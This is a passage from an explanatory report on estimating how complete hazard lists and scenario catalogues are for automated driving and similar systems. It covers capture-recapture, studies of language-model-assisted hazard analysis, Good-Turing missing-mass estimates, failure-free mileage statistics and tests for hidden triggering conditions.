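Suppose the system has 160 hazards. With their shared checklist, the teams could find 100 of these, but nothing in their training points to the other 60. Team A finds 60 of the 100, team B finds 50, and 30 are in common. These are the same figures as before, so the method still estimates that 20 hazards remain, but the true number is 80. The estimate would also be 20 if the checklist left out 600 hazards instead of 60. At best, the method estimates how many hazards the teams could find, which is a form of relative completeness.

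The estimate can also be too low when both teams have some chance of finding every hazard, if the same hazards are easy for both. Suppose the teams work independently and there are 200 hazards, 100 easy and 100 hard. Each team finds 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 60. On average they have 25 easy hazards and one hard hazard in common, which gives an estimated total of 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138. Together they have found 94 different hazards, so the estimate implies that about 44 remain, when the true number is 106.

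More generally, let a and b be the chances that team A and team B find a given hazard, with averages ā and b̄ over all N hazards. For large numbers of hazards, the estimate is roughly

N × āb̄ / (āb̄ + Cov(a, b)),

where the covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the teams tend to find the same hazards easy. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. In the last example, āb̄ is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the covariance is 0.04, which again gives about 138.

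The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in sensors and the other in traffic, each will easily find hazards that the other tends to miss, so the covariance is negative and the overlap is small. This may have happened in the braking study, since STPA and FMEA prompt analysts to look for different things. But neither analyst found a hazard from human error, and if both were unlikely to think of one, that would have made the estimate too low. The counts alone cannot show which effect was larger.

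A company can make the method more useful by choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as software engineers and highway patrol officers, and keeping their lists apart until both have finished. If the teams have similar training, the estimate is better treated as a rough minimum. An estimate of 20 remaining hazards means the search is probably unfinished. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence that the search is complete, because two teams that fill in the same taxonomy could each list the same 50 hazards. The estimated total would then be 50 × 50 / 50 = 50, with no hazards remaining, even if both teams had missed some.

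## Can language models find conditions that human analysts missed?

Capture-recapture works best when the second team's background differs from the first team's. A language model seems a cheap way to get such a team. Its training text covers chemical plants, aircraft, toys and street festivals, so it might list carnival costumes as a problem for a pedestrian detector when a team of automotive engineers would not. But the training text also includes the standards and accident reports that those engineers read, so the model may miss the same conditions they do.

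### How analysts use a model

The simplest approach is to describe a system to a language model and ask for a list of hazards. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, says this does not suit safety engineering, partly because the output often lacks a consistent structure.

Researchers therefore usually take the model through an established method step by step. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) gave ChatGPT a description of a water heater that covered its components, the relations between them, assumptions about its operation, and the events that count as dangerous. They then asked questions based on STPA's guidewords, such as whether the controller could overheat the water by switching on the heater too early. The simplest heater had one control signal and one dangerous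 event, so they asked six questions, one for each guideword.

A program can also generate the questions and require an answer to each. Analysts can run several models and merge their lists, or have a model write test scenes for a simulator.

### Valid, matching or new

Suppose experts have listed ten hazards of an emergency braking system. Model A returns exactly those ten. Model B returns six of them, two real hazards the experts missed, and two entries that make no sense.

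| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid entries | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Entries that match the experts' list | 10 | 6 |
| Real hazards the experts lacked | 0 | 2 |

Model A does better on validity and matching, but only model B makes the list more complete. A researcher who uses the experts' list as an answer key would count model B's two discoveries as mistakes.

To measure validity, Diemert and Weber asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three increasingly complex water heaters and judged the answers themselves, word by word. Fifty answers (64%) contained something correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. One incorrect answer was that the valve letting water into the tank could not affect the temperature of the water leaving it, even though the incoming water has a cooling effect.

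Diemert and Weber's main experiment discouraged new findings because they told ChatGPT in the description that there were no other dangerous events. When they left that sentence out in preliminary trials, ChatGPT's answers included other dangers, such as the water freezing. Of their observations, this one bears most directly on completeness, but they had limited the list on purpose, and engineers already know that water freezes. They also report that reading ChatGPT's explanations often led them to further insights of their own, even when the explanations were wrong.

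In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, produce HAZOP worksheets from a piping diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. This may be because two worksheets can use nearly the same words yet disagree about whether closing a valve raises or lowers the pressure. At those validity rates, an analyst has to read roughly three to five scenarios to find a valid one.

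A benchmark with fixed answers has a similar limit, because a model cannot earn marks for identifying a hazard that the question's author missed. This applies to the 765 multiple-choice questions in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which concludes that models are far from reliable enough for laboratory safety.

Early trials of language models on STPA also focused on whether the output was correct. The slides *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describe asking ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of its answers met the STPA Handbook's definition of a hazard, although the prompt included the Handbook. It listed malfunctions of components such as the thermal control system, whereas a hazard in STPA is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that experts had to correct about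 half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced in a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas. It also reports that a later benchmark by Dokas found large differences between categories of hazard.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on emergency braking and on a system that manages electricity demand, and found that it may be inadequate without human intervention. The journal version also concludes that, with careful design, ChatGPT could outperform human experts. That would make a hazard list more complete only if the model found hazards the experts had missed, rather than just writing better entries for those they already had. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, considered expert review crucial when they automated an automotive hazard analysis. Kaya, Bovell and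 Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses of both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the old models' error rates are mainly of historical interest. But better models would not change what the studies measured. A perfect score for validity and matching would still be model A's result.

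### A full table with a missing row

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that prevents a language model from skipping questions. The model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. A program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, so five controllers with three actions each would give 60 slots, and the program can confirm that every slot has an entry.

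But the model may omit a controller, such as Waymo's remote staff, from the control structure. As in an STPA done by hand, the analysis then includes no questions about that controller, yet every cell in the table is still filled. The tool therefore guarantees completeness only relative to the control structure that the model wrote.

Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on a description of its own design, to see how many of 29 safety principles the analysis would cover. Twenty-one principles concern the analyses the tool writes, such as not inventing evidence. The other eight concern the software around the model, such as logging every call to it. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, together covered 18 of the 21 and all eight of the others. A weaker pair of models covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Both pairs had to fill every slot in the table, so a full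 table does not indicate how many principles the analysis covers.

This is a rare test with a model from 2026, but it measures how well the output matches principles that Tetteh and colleagues had already derived with the same method. A program scored coverage by searching the text for word patterns. When a language model judged coverage instead, its scores agreed only modestly with the program's (kappa 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models' instructions also contained the principles, which could have made the task too easy. In a separate comparison, however, the run without principles in its instructions revealed the most hazards in the software around the model.

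### Machine-written test scenes

Once someone has proposed a condition, engineers can test it in simulation, and language models can help write the scenes. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The language model Qwen3-Coder writes each scene and revises it after a second model, Nemotron 3, criticises it. If the robot performs badly, the program requests similar scenes; otherwise it requests different ones.

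Hodge and colleagues ran 512 of these scenes 50 times each and did the same with two sets of 512 random scenes. The robot completed fewer runs and collided more often in the scenes the models wrote. Some of the hardest had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point.

Part of this advantage may come from crowding. The models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed, while the random scenes had either one to ten obstacles or five to ten. Comparing the models' scenes with random scenes that always had ten obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much the layout mattered. The random scenes covered the room more evenly, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

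A scene in this format specifies the positions, sizes and angles of obstacles and the numbers and positions of tiles. If a model adds a field such as "wet floor", the software treats it as an error. The method can therefore find dangerous combinations of listed attributes but cannot add an omitted one. Engineers who want new attributes could save the rejected fields and read them, although many would probably be nonsense.

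### Does a machine draft narrow the search?

Siddique argues that a model can make an analysis worse even when everything in its draft is correct. The "competence shadow" is Siddique's term for the hazards people fail to consider because they started from the draft. It has four proposed causes:

- The draft's categories influence which hazards reviewers think of.
- Reviewers spend most of their time checking the draft's entries, which leaves less for finding missing ones.
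- Reviewers discard some of their own findings because the draft does not contain them.
- Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

The fault-tree experiments support the first of these, since students and mechanics who saw a pruned tree gave too little weight to the missing branches. The experiments offer less support for self-doubt. Russo and Kolzow found that trust in the tree's author explained none of the underestimate, but their participants were not deciding whether to discard their own findings.

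Siddique compares four ways of working, assuming that a person alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the model alone finds 65%.

| Way of working | Who does what | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The model writes a draft and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent | Three people and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
| Tool only | People do the analysis, and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
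| Human first | A person writes a list, then asks the model for gaps | 90% |

The serial figure comes from multiplying the reviewer's 85% by a factor for each cause:

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68.

The factor 0.8 accounts for the draft's categories, 0.3 is the share of review time left for new hazards, 0.7 is the share of their own findings that reviewers keep, and 0.6 accounts for the shortened schedule. Together, these factors mean reviewers find less than 9% of what the model missed.

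Siddique calls these values illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety work. The factor of 0.3 looks especially low because it assumes that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% of the hazards, while people usually find the easiest ones early.

A simpler calculation avoids all four factors. For the serial approach to equal a person working alone, the reviewer must find (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or 57%, of the issues that the model missed. The argument therefore depends on whether seeing a draft reduces the reviewer's success rate from 85% to below 57%, which an experiment could measure. If the model found 80% of the issues by itself, a rate of 25% would be enough. With Siddique's factors, the model would have to find about 84% by itself to avoid making the result worse. (The paper prints 74%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

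The table does not compare the four ways of working on equal terms. The independent approach has three people. With one person, Siddique's formula gives 84%, slightly worse than that person working without the model. The table also applies time pressure only to the serial figure, which would otherwise be 70%. Siddique suggests a milder factor of 0.85 for time pressure on independent work. Applying that factor to the person's first list would cut the human-first result from 90% to about 81%, below the baseline.

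The human-first approach still beats the serial one under each of these changes. It is also consistent with the advice from the fault-tree research that reviewers should write their own list before they see another. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment measured this effect in consulting work, not in hazard analysis.

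Engineers can likewise write a safety argument themselves first and then ask a model for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument's claims, inferences or evidence. If the argument claims that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 on dry streets in daylight, a useful defeater would be that none of the test drives took place during carnival. An analyst can check each suggestion separately, so a false one wastes time but does not weaken the argument.

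However, a model that receives a finished list or argument may consider only the issues already in it. Siddique calls this "reverse anchoring" and assumes, again without measurements, that it reduces the model's ability to find new issues by 30%. For example, if an argument leaves out remote staff, the model has little reason to question their workload.

### What more models add

To merge lists from several models, analysts must decide which entries describe the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues' tool originally compared identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The current version compares words and accepts a match if the shared words make up at least 40% of the distinct words in the two entries. "Late brake command" and "brake command delayed" match because they share two of four words, but the tool misses the match between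 "car hits pedestrian" and "vehicle strikes person" because they have no words in common. A comparison by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches for most types of entry.

As with human teams, missed matches also make a capture-recapture estimate too high.

Shared gaps cause the opposite error and are harder to detect. Siddique's calculation for independent work assumes that a common blind spot hides 12% of issues from everyone. The three people and the model together miss 12.1%, so the assumed blind spot accounts for almost all the missed issues. If the three people had the same blind spot without the model, removing the model would lower the share of issues found by less than 0.2 percentage points. Adding ten more models with that blind spot could not raise the share above 88%. The 12% is invented, but any real blind spot common to all the models and analysts would also limit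 the share they could find.

Models probably share such gaps, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. Hodge and colleagues noticed what they call confirmation bias when a model criticised its own scenes, which is partly why they use a second model as the critic. They also suggest switching between models to get more varied scenes. This should help with the quirks of a single model, but it cannot supply a fact missing from every model's training data. Czarnecki used two models in his first pass, but most of his catalogue came from recordings.

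Models are most likely to help when a condition has been published but the team doesn't know about it. For example, a model trained on the engineering literature might have pointed the designers of the Millennium Bridge to Fujino and colleagues' paper on a swaying footbridge in Japan. The backlog of requests to Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, depended on the company's own procedures and staffing. A model would need that information in its prompt, and whoever wrote the prompt would have to consider it relevant.

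### A test against later accidents

Researchers could give analysts and a model the design of a system that later had accidents, then count the causes of those accidents that only the model listed. This would show whether the model adds real hazards to the analysts' list. The accidents must be more recent than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may simply reproduce the accident reports.

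For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to assess six products chosen from a database of 8,753 American recalls. Product-safety professionals judged the results. ChatGPT was better at brainstorming possible failures than at giving guidance, which the professionals found too generic and occasionally outlandish.

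The six products included window blinds, whose cords had strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s. A model that lists strangulation is probably repeating its training data. This could still help a manufacturer unaware of the danger, but it is not evidence that the model could have identified it before the first death.

*RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) prepares American recall data for analysis with language models, and similar data could supply cases for a fair test. Choosing recalls issued after the model's training cut-off would not be enough, because a new recall can involve a known hazard, as another recall of window blinds would. Researchers would also have to select causes with no earlier public record and turn off the model's web access.

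Suppose 20 recalls meet these conditions. The model lists the cause in five of them, the analysts list it in four, and both list it in two. The model has then found three causes that the analysts missed, which would be direct evidence that it makes lists more complete. With only 20 cases, though, the true share of such causes that the model lists and the analysts miss could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

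## Can data show how much remains unseen?

A fleet on the road meets conditions whether or not an analyst or a language model has thought of them. Engineers can use the fleet's records to estimate how often it will meet a new condition, but not to identify that condition in advance. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next observation is of a kind not seen before.

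### Kinds that appear only once

The best-known estimate goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

Suppose that a fleet logs 10,000 encounters on the road and its engineers sort them into kinds, such as "cyclist in the lane" or "mattress on the road". They take one encounter out of the log and check whether its kind still appears among the other 9,999. If it doesn't, that encounter would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when its kind appears once in the full log. If the engineers repeat the check for every encounter, the number that would have been new equals f₁, the number of kinds that appear once. Dividing by the number of encounters, n, gives the Good-Turing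 estimate:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n.

If 40 kinds each appear exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%.

The estimate doesn't require knowing how common each kind is. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n independent encounters with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the estimate's average, the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the average missing mass after n − 1 encounters. The estimate therefore lags by one encounter, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

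Chance adds a larger error. The same paper puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.6/n, so the typical error could be as large as 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 encounters. The error is much smaller when few kinds appear only once or twice in the log. If 20 kinds appear twice (f₂ = 20), the approximation √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n gives a standard error of about 0.09 points.

A single kind with a probability of 0.4% would have appeared about 40 times in the log, so the missing 0.4% almost certainly consists of many rarer kinds. The estimate covers only their combined probability. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, results on missing mass do not apply to any single unseen event, so engineers can't use them to work out how likely a particular unlisted condition is.

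### How heavy tails slow the search

If the road had only 100 kinds of encounter, all equally common, the missing mass after n encounters would average 0.99ⁿ. At any stage of the search, about 230 further encounters would cut that average to a tenth of its current value.

The search takes far longer if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning very many rare kinds that together make up a noticeable share of encounters. Suppose the number of kinds seen after n encounters is K(n) = 0.8√n. The chance that the next encounter adds a new kind is the slope of this curve, 0.4/√n.

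| Encounters | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 400 | 0.04% |
| 100,000,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.004% |

Cutting the missing mass tenfold now requires a hundred times as much data. If the number of kinds grew as n^0.75 instead, it would require ten thousand times as much.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two imaginary vehicles to show what this means for testing. Each encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so each encounters about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing. The first vehicle faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Its engineers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second vehicle faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Its engineers see only 1% of them, and after they fix those,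 the vehicle still encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The average rate of surprises cannot distinguish these vehicles, but the Good-Turing estimate can, well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, each vehicle has met about 100 surprises. The first has seen about 37 kinds exactly once, so an estimated 37% of its next surprises will be new. Nearly all of the second vehicle's 100 surprises are of different kinds, so its estimate is close to 100%.

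Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and on one slide he puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any company can afford. Liu and Feng object in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* (2022) that the "long-tail challenge" has no rigorous definition.

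There is some evidence of heavy tails in real driving. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, find that a power law with one or two parameters describes the variation in both human and automated driving, including its rare extremes. But they measured how much behaviour varies, while Koopman's argument depends on the number of kinds of surprise, which could be small even if drivers sometimes behave in extreme ways. A fleet operator could investigate this by plotting the number of kinds of surprise it has logged against miles driven and checking whether the curve flattens.

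### Miles without a failure

Engineers can also count failures without classifying the conditions that led to them. A fatal crash counts whether or not anyone had listed its cause, so this method does not depend on which conditions are listed in the operating domain.

If every mile has the same independent probability p of a failure, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n failure-free miles, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, such confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%.

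In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied such statistics to driverless cars. They concluded that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, according to the abstract quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares its results with theirs, using a target of 0.872 fatalities per 100 million miles, which is 20% below the 2013 rate of 1.09 for human drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no worse than human drivers. If its true rate were 20% below the human rate and fatalities occurred during the test, it would need about 5 billion miles, with about 43 fatalities.

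These distances once seemed far beyond any fleet. Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's total in 2020 at more than 20 million autonomous miles, but by 2026 Waymo was comparing its cars with human drivers over 170 million driverless miles. Even with no fatalities, 170 million miles would only show that the fatality rate is below 1.76 per 100 million miles, a limit still above the human rate. But an event that happens once every million miles would be expected about 170 times over that distance, which is plenty for a comparison.

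The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor the conditions change. Waymo's August 2025 software release introduced the fault with school buses, so miles driven with the previous software could not have revealed it. A company that updates its software every few months has to either argue that miles driven with earlier versions are still valid evidence or start counting again from zero.

### Combining miles with earlier evidence

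The rule of three does not use what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with test results by starting from a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior they choose.

Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for much less in their method, conservative Bayesian inference. An engineer states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious goal ε. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. To support a claim that the rate is at most p, which is higher than ε, this prior puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is approximately

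θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

The table applies this to the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, with a goal one hundred times lower.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence of matching the human rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Someone who was 90% confident before the test needs a quarter of the miles that the rule of three requires. Failures during the test can reverse this advantage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* finds that, with 43 fatalities, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives the paper considers.

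The saving depends on the 90% being justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this number on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. This would be reasonable for a simple emergency-stop system with a long history, but few driverless fleets have such a history. Engineers who instead derive their confidence from tests of the declared domain may leave out the risk from unlisted conditions, because including it requires assigning a probability to the catch-all hypothesis that the next failure will have none of the listed causes.

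### When to stop collecting scenarios

A developer who builds tests from recorded traffic needs to know when the recordings contain enough types of scenario. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set.

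A developer first sorts recorded scenarios into types and calculates how common each type is. The developer then adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability and scales down the other probabilities so that the total remains 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The developer can stop recording if the real recordings contain more scenarios than, say, 95% of these runs needed, and no new type has appeared.

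For an imaginary type with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the simulations required 2,991 samples when there were 15 known types and 3,001 when there were 45. The number of known types hardly mattered because they were common enough to appear long before the imaginary one. This is the rule of three in another form, since 3 / 3,000 is 1 in 1,000.

In another example, a developer has 50,000 samples and wants 99% certainty about types with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The rule requires 46,561 samples, so the developer can stop collecting. For types ten times rarer, the developer would need 512,982 samples.

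Hauer and colleagues conclude from the first of these figures that there is a 99% probability that no such type remains. The calculation shows only that the recordings would have had a 99% chance of including such a type if it existed. The probability that it exists also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. The rule also limits the probability of each unseen type separately, so many rarer types could still add up to a substantial share of traffic. Counting the types that appear only once would help developers notice this.

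Three of the four sets of frequencies in the study are invented. The fourth comes from real recordings, but researchers had sorted these by hand into six types, so a seventh could not appear.

### Two kinds under one label

All methods that count kinds depend on how engineers separate them. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 lane closures. Cones mark 998, one is a police traffic break, and one is a lane blocked by a parked work vehicle. With three labels, two kinds appear once, and the Good-Turing estimate is 2 / 1,000, or 0.2%. If an engineer merges the two odd cases under "closure without cones", that kind appears twice, no kind appears once, and the estimate falls to zero.

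The merged label also makes the next traffic break look familiar, even though the fleet has encountered only one. A closure marked by burning flares would also look familiar if someone filed it under "closure without cones".

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to categorize three-second scenarios, each with up to nine vehicles, from drone recordings of German motorways. They then applied the rule of Hauer and colleagues. The table shows how many samples they needed to be 95% certain of seeing every category, including an undiscovered one with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

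| Categories | Samples needed | Are the 9,841 training samples enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

A developer could therefore make an incomplete collection look complete by using broader categories, without recording any more traffic. The figures are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations, far fewer than their accuracy target required. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common, unlike on a real motorway.

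Very narrow categories cause the opposite problem. If a label includes the exact position of every car, no two encounters ever match, and the estimated missing mass is 100% however long the fleet drives. The central measure in *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) is the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. The paper reports a value of about 95% at τ = 5 for two very different datasets, one of movements recorded by wearable sensors and one of 275 hospital admissions, and concludes that such gaps are a general feature of machine learning.

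The agreement is less informative than it appears. Pal and colleagues calculated the 95% using each state's share of the recorded data as its probability, so a state that never appeared has a probability of zero. The figure therefore measures how thinly the labels divide the recordings, and dividing 275 admissions among detailed diagnosis codes will inevitably leave most codes with only a few patients. They are right, however, that merging states into broader ones can only make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

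Engineers can draw the right boundaries only if they already know which attributes affect safety. Roßberg and colleagues criticise coverage measures based on predefined tags, such as those in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), because tags cannot reveal scenarios outside the predefined set. Learned categories partly avoid this problem, but Roßberg and colleagues base theirs only on the positions and speeds of vehicles. A flooded lane could therefore form its own category only if it changed how the cars moved, and a pedestrian's costume could not form one at all.

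### What the sample leaves out

An estimate of what remains unseen is also reliable only if future conditions resemble the sample. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. Likewise, a log from ordinary weeks gives a poor estimate of how many new kinds of conditions a fleet will meet during carnival. Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the world keeps changing, so a fleet can never finish collecting data.

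Encounters must also be independent. If a kangaroo stands beside the road for two seconds and a camera takes 25 frames a second, the log contains 50 frames of the same encounter. An engineer who counts frames will record a kind seen 50 times instead of once, which makes the missing mass look too small.

Finally, somebody or something has to recognise a new kind as new. If the log contains only what the pedestrian detector reports, people in costumes whom it misses never enter the log, and those it reports as ordinary pedestrians enter under a familiar label. Either way, the estimate of how many kinds remain unseen is lowest where the detector is worst at recognising new ones.

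### New and dangerous are different things

The diagram that ISO 21448 uses for known and unknown scenarios can be misread in a similar way. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the diagram's areas represent the number of scenarios, not their risk. For example, a new kind of plastic bag might appear every day and add to the number of scenarios without hurting anyone.

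Suppose that 0.4% of encounters on one road are of a new kind and 1 in 1,000 of these ends in a crash. New kinds then cause 4 crashes per million encounters. On another road, only 0.01% of encounters are new, but 1 in 10 of these ends in a crash. That gives 10 crashes per million, so the second road is more dangerous even though new kinds are rarer there.

Pal and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each state's probability by a weight for its consequences. In their wearable-sensor data, walking downstairs makes up 8.6% of recordings and falling forwards 7.3%, and both have fewer than the 150 recordings required in that example. With illustrative weights of 0.6 and 1, the contributions become 5.2% and 7.3%, so collecting more data on falls takes priority. An engineer cannot choose such a weight for a condition that nobody has described.

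Other recent methods estimate how often a system fails in each situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested an object detector on a large collection of driving images. The detector found about 65% of people overall, a figure that looked precise because it came from 24,650 cases. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. Their method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation, which gives an estimated detection rate of 6/24, or 25%, and it reports high uncertainty because there are so few cases. But Herd and colleagues define situations by declared attributes such as weather and time of day, so their method would average a group of people in costumes with everyone else seen in clear daylight.

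*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a novel triggering condition to represent variation between scenes that the known conditions don't explain. The risk model can therefore include an unlisted condition before anyone has named it, provided that its effects appear in the recorded scenes.

An engineer could avoid estimating how dangerous new kinds are by assuming that every one of them causes a crash. The missing mass would then be an upper limit on the probability of harm from unseen kinds. Under the square-root growth described above, lowering this limit to 1 in 100 million would take 1.6 million billion encounters. Counting crashes directly would establish the same limit at 95% confidence after only 300 million crash-free encounters, and would cover known and unknown kinds together. Counting kinds is still useful for prevention,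 because engineers can investigate a strange encounter when it first appears in the log, without waiting for a crash.

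## How can a missing attribute be detected from failures and live operation?

Crashes and near misses can reveal a gap in a list of operating conditions even when nobody has noticed anything new on the road. If the list includes everything that affects a pedestrian detector, the detector's misses under any one combination of listed conditions, such as a dry city street in daylight, should occur at random. If the misses cluster on certain days or in certain places even though the listed conditions are the same, the cause is probably something outside the list.

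### Testing for leftover variation

Suppose a fleet makes 50 drives in that cell and passes 200 pedestrians on each. Engineers check the recordings and find that the detector missed 100 people, or 1%. If each pedestrian had the same 1% chance of being missed, independently of the others, the misses per drive would average 2, with a variance of 200 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98.

Now suppose that 48 of the drives had one miss each, while two drives during carnival had 26 each. The average is still 2, but the variance is 24.5. Engineers can measure the mismatch with

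X² = Σ (mᵢ − 2)² / 1.98,

where mᵢ is the number of misses on drive i. Chance alone would give a value of about 49, plus or minus 10 or so. Here X² is 606, so some drives clearly differed from the others in a way that the list does not record.

The test needs no attribute for clothing, but it does need groups that correlate with the hidden feature, as the date does here. Suppose instead that 2% of pedestrians wear costumes all year round, spread randomly over the drives, and that the detector misses half of them and nobody else. Every missed pedestrian is then in costume, but the test finds nothing because the detector still misses 1% of pedestrians and the variance is still 1.98.

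A high X² also doesn't identify the cause. Engineers have to work out what the two unusual drives had in common, which they can do only if it was recorded. Camera images would show the costumes, but a log of positions and speeds would not. Clusters can also have trivial causes, such as counting several frames of the same person as separate misses.

### Traffic density and a lidar's misses

Adee and colleagues tried a test of this kind on real data in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. They used a neural network to detect vehicles in data from four lidars on a car's roof, recorded mostly on European motorways.

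Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from each condition to whatever it influences. Occlusion (something hides the vehicle), truncation (part of the vehicle is out of view) and reflection had arrows leading to "missed detection". Weather, road condition and illumination were further back in the chain. The team then estimated the probabilities by counting cases in 80% of the data. For example, if the detector missed 20 of 1,000 vehicles with the same combination of conditions, the probability of a miss for that combination would be 2%.

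Next, the team compared the remaining 20% of the data with these probabilities. An outcome counted as surprising if fewer than 5% of the outcomes in the first part of the data were equally or less probable. The program flagged a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes were surprising, so one surprising miss among ten vehicles was enough. On average, it flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to review.

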